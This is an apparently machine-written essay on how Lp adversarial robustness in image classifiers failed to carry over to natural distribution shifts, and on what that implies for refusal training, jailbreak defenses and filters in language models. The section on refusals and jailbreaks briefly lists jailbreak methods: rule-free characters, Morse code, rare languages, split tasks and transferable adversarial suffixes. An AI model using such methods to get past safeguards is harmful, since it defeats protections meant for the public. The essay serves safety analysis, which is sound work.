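# What the limits of Lp robustness imply for AI safety defenses built against specific threats

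## Lp robustness, safety training and the argument that links them

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs someone has altered to make a model fail. Much of it developed around image classifiers, which assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, and around alterations too small for a person to notice. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now face a similar problem. They train a model to decline harmful requests, and people reword the requests until it complies. A common remedy is to find inputs that cause failures and train the model on them, as image researchers were already doing in the 2010s. It is an open question how much this makes language models more reliable in cases the training doesn't cover, and image researchers have studied that question for longer.

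### Adversarial examples and Lp balls

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the ones that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so the fault was not specific to one network.

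The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow et al. then shifted each color value by about one step on the 256-step scale that ordinary image files use. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

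The shifts looked like noise, but Goodfellow and colleagues had calculated them. For every value in the picture, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then moved it in that direction by the same tiny amount. They explained that this works because the tiny changes add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. The effect grows with n, and a photograph has many thousands of values, yet no single value changes by more than ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

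To study such attacks, researchers needed a rule for what counts as a small change. Write δ for the list of changes to all the values in an image. Two measures of its size, both from the mathematical family of Lp norms, dominate the literature:

- the largest-change norm (p = ∞): ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|
- the Euclidean norm (p = 2): ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

An Lp-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, measured by one of these norms, is at most a fixed limit ε. All the images within that limit of the original form an Lp ball around it. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses the largest-change norm with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attacker change every value by up to 8.

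The Euclidean norm instead limits the combined size of all the changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) sets this limit as high as ε = 0.5, with color values on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of that to move one value by half its range, or spread it over a typical 224-by-224-pixel photograph and move each value by about a third of one step. Both balls are small enough that sliding a detailed photograph a few pixels sideways usually takes it outside them, although a person would hardly notice the change. A second photograph of the same panda is much further away.

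Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to withstand such alterations. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, and it reduced the error rate on their adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on inputs with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples.

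Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as a single problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over the data. S is the set of permitted perturbations, which for Mądry and colleagues was a largest-change ball. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the δ in S that makes the model most wrong. The outer minimum is the defense, which chooses the weights that minimize the average loss under that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it by repeatedly taking a small step that raises the loss and moving the image back into the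 ball if the step has left it.

This formulation is attractive because it offers a guarantee rather than a list of failed attacks. If the loss stays low for every δ in S, then no permitted attack succeeds, including attacks nobody has thought of. But the guarantee covers only perturbations in S. The formula does not reward the model for behaving well outside that set, and Mądry and colleagues left richer notions of visual similarity to future work. Even within S, their results fell well short of the ideal, with their best CIFAR-10 network classifying 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

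### Shifts that nobody designs

Most of the variation a classifier encounters in use, such as differences in cameras, lighting, backgrounds and objects, is not caused by an attacker. A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that arises in real, unmodified data. Taori and colleagues contrast it with synthetic shifts, in which researchers modify existing images to test a model, and count Lp attacks as synthetic.

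The plainest case comes from an attempt to avoid any shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the photograph collection the field had used to measure progress for most of a decade. They took new pictures from Flickr, the original source, with upload dates from a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labeling instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues equated the loss to roughly five years of progress. They attributed it to the new pictures being slightly harder. They did not think the models had simply overfitted to the old test set, because the models that ranked highest on it also ranked highest on the new one. Taori and colleagues note that people do about equally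 well on both sets.

Other natural shifts are easier to see. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images in the same categories as ImageNet. A pencil drawing of a panda keeps the outline found in a photograph but loses most of the color and texture. An attacker restricted to a ball of radius 8/255 could not turn the photograph into the drawing.

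### Refusals, jailbreaks and filters

A language model learns from a large body of text, some of which describes how to do harm. Without further training, it may answer a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes two kinds of data for this training. Demonstrations pair a harmful request with a suitable refusal, which the model learns to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a request with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and label the harmless answer as better. Training on these comparisons makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

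Developers mix in examples of helpful answers to ordinary questions, because a model that declined every request would be harmless but useless. The model therefore has to learn the boundary between requests it should answer and requests it should decline from examples of both. A model that declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones has put the boundary in the wrong place, an error called over-refusal.

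A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards, lists others, such as putting the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions for separate conversations. According to the report, many leading models now resist most of the techniques it lists, but people keep finding new ones. Shah and colleagues describe a program that automatically searches for strings of text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Strings it found using only openly available models also worked on closed commercial ones, much as one perturbation could fool two image networks.

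Shah and colleagues write that the basic defense against jailbreaks is to search for inputs that break the model, train it to behave correctly on them, and repeat, as image researchers did. They do not expect this to be enough. They point out that image classifiers remain easy to fool after a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers, at least for an attacker who can inspect the model's weights.

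Developers also put filters around the model. A filter may be a second, smaller model that reads the user's request, the draft answer or both and estimates the chance of harm, or a probe, which is a lightweight program that reads the main model's internal activity. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system can block the answer, end the conversation or pass the question to a weaker model. A stricter threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate users. Developers usually run several safeguards together, reasoning that one may catch an input that another misses.

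### The argument in steps

The connection between the two fields is an old one. OpenAI, in a post on the panda example, called adversarial examples a concrete problem in AI safety that researchers could work on in the short term. Robey's doctoral thesis treats small perturbations, distribution shifts and jailbreaks as three parts of one subject. The argument at issue here uses the connection differently, as a warning:

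1. Training against Lp-bounded perturbations gave image models little reliability under natural shifts.
2. The cause was the narrowness of the perturbation set.
3. Refusal training, jailbreak defenses and similar safeguards are also built and tested against a narrow set of cases.

Conclusion: success on that set is weak evidence of reliability outside it.

Step 1 is an empirical claim that rests mainly on a comparison by Taori and colleagues. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. They also found exceptions, so step 1 should give a figure for each kind of shift, showing how far a model's accuracy under that shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

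The argument depends mostly on step 2. It carries over to chatbots only if the image models failed because the set was narrow. A poor result has many possible causes, and several would be peculiar to images, or to the networks and datasets of those years. If one of these explains the failure, the image results have no bearing on chatbots.

Part of step 3 is well supported. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so it describes the contest with attackers as a game of cat and mouse. In an earlier update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers could find openings if safeguards do not generalize from training to varied real-world settings. But the comparison with an Lp ball is loose. An Lp ball has an exact boundary, and adversarial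 training aims to make the model robust at every point inside it. No one has defined such a boundary for "requests for help with a bomb". Developers train on a collection of examples and hope the model learns the idea behind them, which it may. How narrow safeguards are in practice therefore has to be measured separately for each kind.

Another gap between the premises and the conclusion is that the shifts in step 1 involve no attacker, while many of the failures that worry AI developers do. If a safeguard fails when ordinary people word a request in ordinary ways, an attacker can find those wordings too. But holding up under ordinary variation would not show that a safeguard can withstand someone searching for a way through.

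Passing a test is weak evidence of reliability when a safeguard that is unreliable outside the test set would probably have passed too. Suppose a developer gives a new safeguard a 50% chance of holding up outside its test set, and that safeguards that hold up pass the test 95% of the time, while those that don't pass it 80% of the time. A pass then raises the 50% to about 54%. If the safeguards that don't hold up passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise it to about 90%. These figures are invented, but they show that the dispute is about how often a defense that is fragile elsewhere still does well on the cases it was built for.

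The three steps do not show that defenses built against a narrow set of cases are worthless, though their modest conclusion is easy to confuse with this stronger claim. That claim needs a further premise, either that the cases inside the set do no harm or that an attacker loses nothing by leaving the set. Taori and colleagues wrote that their results on images were no reason to stop work on adversarial examples, which they called a genuine security problem.

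Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) came closer to the harsh view in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they argued that most papers on such defenses had studied abstract toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. Their complaint is about which set the researchers chose, so it applies much less to a filter for questions about biological weapons, where the cases inside the set are the ones people fear. Such a filter can be worth having even if a good score on its own test is weak evidence of how it handles anything else.

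Any of the three steps could fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test. The first to test is the claim about how the image models performed on unaltered photographs.

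## How Lp-robust image models did on natural shifts

A model can score higher than another on shifted photographs because it is a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues found that this explained many of the robustness gains in earlier papers. They therefore begin their comparison by separating a model's robustness from its ordinary accuracy.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. Model A classifies 80% of the standard test images correctly and 75% of the shifted ones. Model B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while A's drops only five, so they would call A the more robust model.

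To work out what accuracy to expect under a shift, they took 78 standard models, which had learned from ImageNet's usual training images without any attempt to make them robust. They plotted each model's accuracy on the standard test set against its accuracy on the shifted one. The points lie close to a straight line, once both accuracies are on a logit scale (log(a/(1 − a)) for an accuracy a), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The line gives a function β(x), the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

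ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. A model with no special robustness has ρ = 0.

Relative robustness compares a model f′ that has had some treatment, such as adversarial training, with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose the line predicts 64% for a model with 80% standard accuracy and 76% for one with 90%. (These two predictions are invented.) Model A then has an effective robustness of 75 − 64 = 11 points, and model B has none. If A is the result of adversarially training B, its relative robustness is 75 − 76 = −1. The trained model does much better on shifted images than its standard accuracy predicts, but slightly worse than it did before the training. Effective and relative robustness differ by 12 points because the line predicts a 12-point drop in accuracy on shifted images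 when standard accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

Taori and colleagues argue that a useful treatment should score above zero on both measures, because a damaged model can still score well on effective robustness. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under any shift, since its accuracy is the same on every test set.

### New photographs of the same categories

The rest of the 204 models included 86 with some treatment meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or deliberately altered training images, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Taori and colleagues tested the models on seven natural shifts and on synthetic changes, including 38 kinds of image corruption (such as noise, blur and simulated fog) and four Lp attacks, two sizes in each of the two norms.

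ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt from Flickr, gives the cleanest comparison because the line fits the standard models almost perfectly. The models that best withstood Lp attacks did not sit highest above that line, as they should have if Lp robustness carried over to new photographs. With the standard models excluded, the correlation between robustness to Lp attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The correlation for robustness to image corruptions was 0.24.

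ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gets 76% of ImageNet's test images right and averages 21% under the four attacks. A version adversarially trained with a largest-change limit of 8/255 averages 47% under attack. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 1.35 points above the line, but it gets only 48% of the ordinary ImageNet images right. The standard ResNet-50 would have to lose 28 points on ImageNetV2 to score that low, and the typical loss is about 12. Most of the other adversarially trained models had an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −0.5 and +0.6 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

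Taori and colleagues also computed the correlation for the other natural shifts, using a fuller calculation that changes the ImageNetV2 figures by 0.01. ObjectNet shows everyday objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to Lp attacks |
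|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

It is fair to say that Lp robustness did not transfer to ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, but it did transfer to nearby video frames, where it was a better predictor than robustness to corruptions.

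### Video frames

For those two rows, Taori and colleagues took an anchor frame from a video and up to 20 neighboring frames that people had judged similar to it. A model got credit only if it labeled all of them correctly. The standard score was accuracy on the anchor frames. This natural shift is much like an Lp attack, because the changes are small and the score depends on the worst of them. But camera movement can take a frame outside the Lp balls used in training, so the models were dealing with changes they had not been trained on.

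The Lp-robust models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues averaged only over variants of ResNet-50, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The same variants had an average effective robustness of 4.3 and 3.9 points, so the contrast does not come from comparing different networks. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the training put a ResNet-50 about 4 points above the accuracy predicted from its ordinary accuracy, but the loss of ordinary accuracy lowered that prediction by about 13 points.

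For labeling video, the network without adversarial training would usually have been the better choice. The adversarially trained network changed its answer less from frame to frame, but more of its answers were wrong to begin with. It could still be preferable where a flickering label does more harm than a consistently wrong one, though it is hard to think of many such uses.

The single frames of YTBB-Robust gave a similar result. Two Lp-robust ResNet-50s each had 6.4 points of effective robustness, but in most cases such models had no positive relative robustness. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily JPEG-compressed images had slightly less effective robustness, 5.4 points, but 6.3 points of relative robustness. So a synthetic treatment could help on these frames without the loss of standard accuracy that came with Lp robustness. JPEG compression did not help consistently on the other natural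 shifts, and Taori and colleagues could not explain why it worked on this one.

### Paintings, sketches and toys

The largest gains came on images that look nothing like slightly altered photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's labelers had instructions to collect only photographs, so a model trained on it has seen few such images.

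When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison, one adversarially trained model reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it classified more renditions correctly than it would have without the robustness treatment. The 17-point difference between the two figures is roughly what the model lost through its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. It was one of three models that also gained on both measures on ImageNet-Sketch. These models included layers meant to remove noise from the network's internal signals, so adversarial training may not account for all of the gains.

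Another method, AdvProp, trains on Lp-bounded perturbations but avoids most of the loss in accuracy. One AdvProp model classified 57.8% of ImageNet-R correctly, the best result for any model without extra data, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate classifier than ResNet-50, from 84.3% to 85.1% on ordinary ImageNet images, and its effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 from 0.3 to 0.7 points. That last gain is tiny, but training on adversarial examples evidently does not have to reduce accuracy.

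Hendrycks and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with a largest-change limit of 4/255 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions from 36.1% to 31.4%, a relative robustness of −4.7 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories fell much further, from 92.1% to 74.9%. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 56 points to 43.5, so judging the model by the gap alone would make the training look successful.

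On the same test set, one adversarially trained model gained 5.7 points and another lost 4.7. The models differ in size and design, and the two papers don't isolate the reason for the different results. The gain shows that transfer to a very different kind of image is possible, but it is weak evidence that the next model will transfer too.

### The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly in reply to an early version of the paper by Taori and colleagues, objecting to the broader suggestion that robustness to synthetic changes has little to do with robustness in the real world. To test it, they collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and compared results on these with results on artificially blurred images. Every treatment that helped on their benchmark of simulated corruptions also helped on the real blur.

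The paper's own method, DeepAugment, creates extra training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network while randomly altering its weights and internal signals. Combining it with AugMix, which applies random sequences of simple edits, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 7 on the blurry photographs, while lowering it by 0.1 points on ordinary images. These useful gains came from purely synthetic changes, so they are evidence against any general rule that training on such changes does not carry over to natural shifts.

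Taori and colleagues then tested the DeepAugment models and largely agreed about ImageNet-R, where they measured 10 to 11 points of effective robustness, but they measured none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had also trained classifiers to recognize types of business from photographs of North American storefronts. A plain ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27% there and 57% on storefronts in France. The best of their augmentations lowered the French error rate only to 55%.

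By this point the two groups disagree mostly about emphasis. Both report that synthetic training helps with some natural shifts and not others, and both recommend testing on several. Hendrycks and colleagues report worse results for Lp training than Taori and colleagues do. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the highest error of any model in their main comparisons on both ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs. Adversarial training raised its error on the photographs from 58.7% to 71.6%. The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues succeeds against a claim about synthetic changes in general, which step 1 does not need.

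### Larger and more diverse training data

In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, only training on more, and more varied, data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had about 1.5. A network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had −0.23. One of the strongest models trained on that collection lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6.

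On ImageNet-R the Instagram models did far better, with up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, while several other models with large training sets had close to none. Taori et al. and Hendrycks et al. both warn that the Instagram training data may have contained many drawings and paintings, since people post them there. If so, renditions were not a shift for those models.

More training data alone does not seem to improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of it, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they cut the number of categories from 1,000 to as few as 125. They acknowledge that shrinking ImageNet may not show what happens when a dataset grows far beyond its size.

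A much larger gain came in 2021 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the web. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates which of CLIP's differences from earlier classifiers caused the gain. The possible causes were the number of training images, where they came from, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts to classify, and the training objective.

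To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one model on these images with the captions and another with ordinary category labels. Both models followed about the same line, and neither came near CLIP's robustness. A second experiment used a web collection of 15 million images and removed almost all the language. A CLIP model trained on that collection scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted test sets. An image-only model, which used captions only to look up category names, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's.

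The prompts and the training objective also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Across more than a hundred variations in the prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and it rose no more than it would have from mixing in random guesses. Models trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. To rule out the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with fractions of a dataset. They concluded that the remaining candidate, the source of the images, accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness.

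The experiments support that conclusion well, but they swap one whole source of images for another, so they don't show which property of the source matters. Fang and colleagues name diversity, the obvious candidate, but they did not vary it by itself. Part of the effect may also come from training data that already includes images like the test images, as with the drawings on Instagram. That poorly explains the result on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs, because CLIP halved the loss there too.

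Unlike adversarial training, a different change in training made image models considerably more reliable under natural shifts without making them worse at ordinary photographs. This contrast matters for step 1 because it shows that such reliability was achievable.

### Newer and larger models

The networks in the 2020 comparison are small and old by current standards, and more recent studies only partly cover the question. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes closest in its training method. It reports on 40 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned against largest-change perturbations of up to 4/255 and then tested on other Lp attacks and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. These tests are all synthetic, and the paper acknowledges a remaining gap with the real world. It cites a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues, who found that synthetic robustness predicts natural robustness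 much better when the synthetic tests cover a broad range. If that finding holds up, the near-zero correlation on ImageNetV2 is due more to the Lp tests being narrow than to their being synthetic.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models, some trained on as many as 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change, including ImageNet-R, and measured the failure rate, which is how often a model misclassified a changed image after classifying the original correctly. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a model ten times as large with a rate 13.4 points lower. Careful selection of the data could make up for a smaller quantity. The lowest failure rate, 10.3%, came from a DINOv2 model trained on a curated collection, and two other models trained on about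 155 times as much data nearly matched it. This fits the earlier finding that the amount of training data matters less than its source.

In a small experiment on narrow training in the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images partly covered by colored geometric patterns. The networks then handled patterns with a different structure, but not patterns in new colors. These patterns are not Lp-bounded perturbations, but the result shows that training on one set of changes can carry over to some new changes and not others. A single test outside the set may therefore make the training look more or less general than it is.

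*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence on the other side. It compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, using more than 100,000 models. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple alterations of the training images, like those in AugMix, did best overall. This pattern could be partly because some methods just produce better classifiers, but it still suggests that a method aimed at one problem often has wider benefits.

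The 26 methods did not include standard Lp adversarial training, though two of them added adversarial noise to create extra training images. Jeon and colleagues' findings therefore don't affect step 1, but they make it riskier to treat Lp training as typical of all narrow training, because it may have been an unusually poor choice.

A direct test on current models would measure the effective and relative robustness of large adversarially trained networks on natural shifts. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) is work in that direction. It covers making vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, more robust to adversarial attacks, and its test sets include ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The case for step 1 still rests mainly on networks from 2020 and earlier. It is uncertain how well results from those networks apply to adversarial training that starts from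 a model like CLIP, which already has much of the robustness that ImageNet models lacked. Such training could increase that robustness, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

### Step 1 reworded

The original claim of little reliability under natural shifts is accurate for new photographs of familiar objects, too strong for nearby video frames and wrong for at least one model on paintings and sketches. It also leaves out the cost, which in several cases turned a gain in effective robustness into a loss for the user. A version that fits the evidence would be:

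1. In the ImageNet models that researchers have compared, training against Lp-bounded perturbations improved reliability under natural shifts only a little on average. The effect depended on the kind of shift, from almost none on new photographs to a large gain for some models on renditions, and it often came at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

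## Why training against small perturbations did not carry over

According to step 2, the results were weak because the perturbation set was too narrow. This is plausible, since a ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph contains no new backgrounds, camera angles or weather, but there are other possible causes. The adversarially trained networks also lost ordinary accuracy, and they may have had too few images to learn from. Either problem could have hurt them under natural shifts, whatever perturbations the researchers had picked. If narrowness was the cause, training on more varied changes should have made the networks more widely reliable.

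### Noise and fog

There was a good reason to expect some transfer, at least to random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images come from the same region of images that a network gets wrong. They start from a linear classifier, for which a flat surface separates right answers from wrong ones. Add random noise of standard deviation σ to every value in a correctly classified image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The Euclidean distance from the original image to the nearest mistake is then

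d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest mistake is about 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 away. Only one noisy copy in a hundred is a mistake, yet there is a mistake more than 20 times closer than the typical copy. Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most images fell close to the linear formula.

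On this account, pushing nearby errors further away should also reduce errors on noisy images, and it did. But adversarial training made networks worse at classifying images with simulated fog or reduced contrast. Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with simulated corruptions at five levels of severity. At the most severe level, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% for contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% for fog. A later critique mistakenly attributed the contrast figures to fog.

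Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain the difference by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves, which change slowly across the picture, form broad areas of light and color, while high-frequency waves form edges and grain. Random noise has much more of its energy in the high frequencies than a photograph does, whereas fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low ones. Networks can use both kinds of pattern. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures containing only fine detail that people can barely see, it classified about half of them correctly.

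They hypothesize that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. To test this, they put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network and trained that network without adversarial examples. They also tried AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mix of ordinary image edits, but left out its brightness and contrast edits because those changes appear in the test. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five severities.

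| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fine detail filtered out | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise (a fine grain) | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

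The filter produced the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. AutoAugment's results support step 2 more directly, because its varied edits improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions without reducing it on unaltered images.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became better at withstanding low-frequency waves but worse at fog, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much useful information, but that broad patterns contain too much of what it needs. Frequency therefore explains the results on noise better than those on fog, and matching the frequencies of the training noise to those of fog did not make the robustness carry over.

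Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found reason to doubt that errors under attack closely resemble errors on ordinary images. They used an artificial classification problem where they knew the true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, while adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. When they restricted the attacker to images that the problem could actually produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary ones. Much of adversarial training may therefore be on images that a camera would never produce.

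Researchers disagreed in 2019 about what such findings meant. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks use patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. Critics replied that this was a special case of the familiar problem of networks relying on superficial correlations and failing when these change. In their view, adversarial training had not made networks robust but only biased them toward different superficial patterns. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that Lp-bounded perturbations are a very small part of what a network should withstand, but said they were studying the mismatch between the patterns that networks use and the ones people use. The two sides differed over what to study, and neither defended the Lp ball as a stand-in for the changes a classifier encounters in use.

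### Misleading cues

Ducks usually appear in front of water, so a network can often recognize them by recognizing the water. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues that adversarial training can make a network depend more on cues like this.

For example, suppose each picture has two features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often. The true feature is always 0.4y. The background is 2y in 90% of pictures and −2y in the rest. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, as under an L∞ limit.

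A rule that uses only the sign of the true feature is right on every unaltered picture. But the attacker can move 0.4 to −0.1, so the rule is always wrong under attack. A rule that uses only the sign of the background is right 90% of the time with or without the attacker, since moving 2 by 0.5 leaves at least 1.5. No rule can do better than 90% under attack, because the attacker can set the true feature to 0 for both labels, leaving only the background to tell them apart.

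Adversarial training would therefore produce the background rule rather than the true-feature rule. If the attacker is then removed and the background becomes uninformative, matching the label only half the time, the true-feature rule is still 100% accurate, but the background rule drops to 50%.

A third rule does well everywhere by using the true feature when it is above 0.1 or below −0.1 and the background otherwise. The attacker cannot push the true feature more than 0.1 to the wrong side, so this rule also reaches 90% under attack.

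| Rule | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Uninformative background, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Background only | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| True feature if clear, otherwise background | 100% | 90% | 100% |

So the attacker does not force the network to give up the true feature. But adversarial training scores a rule only on the worst version of each picture, and the second and third rules get the same score.

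Adding background swaps to the set of permitted changes would not be enough in this example, because both features would then be useless under attack and no rule could beat guessing. To steer training toward the true feature, the researchers would also have to restrict changes in that feature to less than 0.4.

Moayeri and colleagues find a similar condition in linear models with many features. Under the largest-change norm, adversarial training increases reliance on misleading features only if those features have a larger scale than the true ones, as the background does above. Under the Euclidean norm, it does so at any scale, because the perturbation's total size is limited and each additional feature forces the attacker to spread it more thinly.

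They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each norm. On ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new backgrounds, they compared accuracy when the background came from another picture of the same class with accuracy when it came from a random class. Nine of the ten networks trained under the Euclidean norm lost more accuracy from the random-class backgrounds than ordinary networks did. One of them lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and waterbirds onto land and water, all ten Euclidean-norm networks had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary networks.

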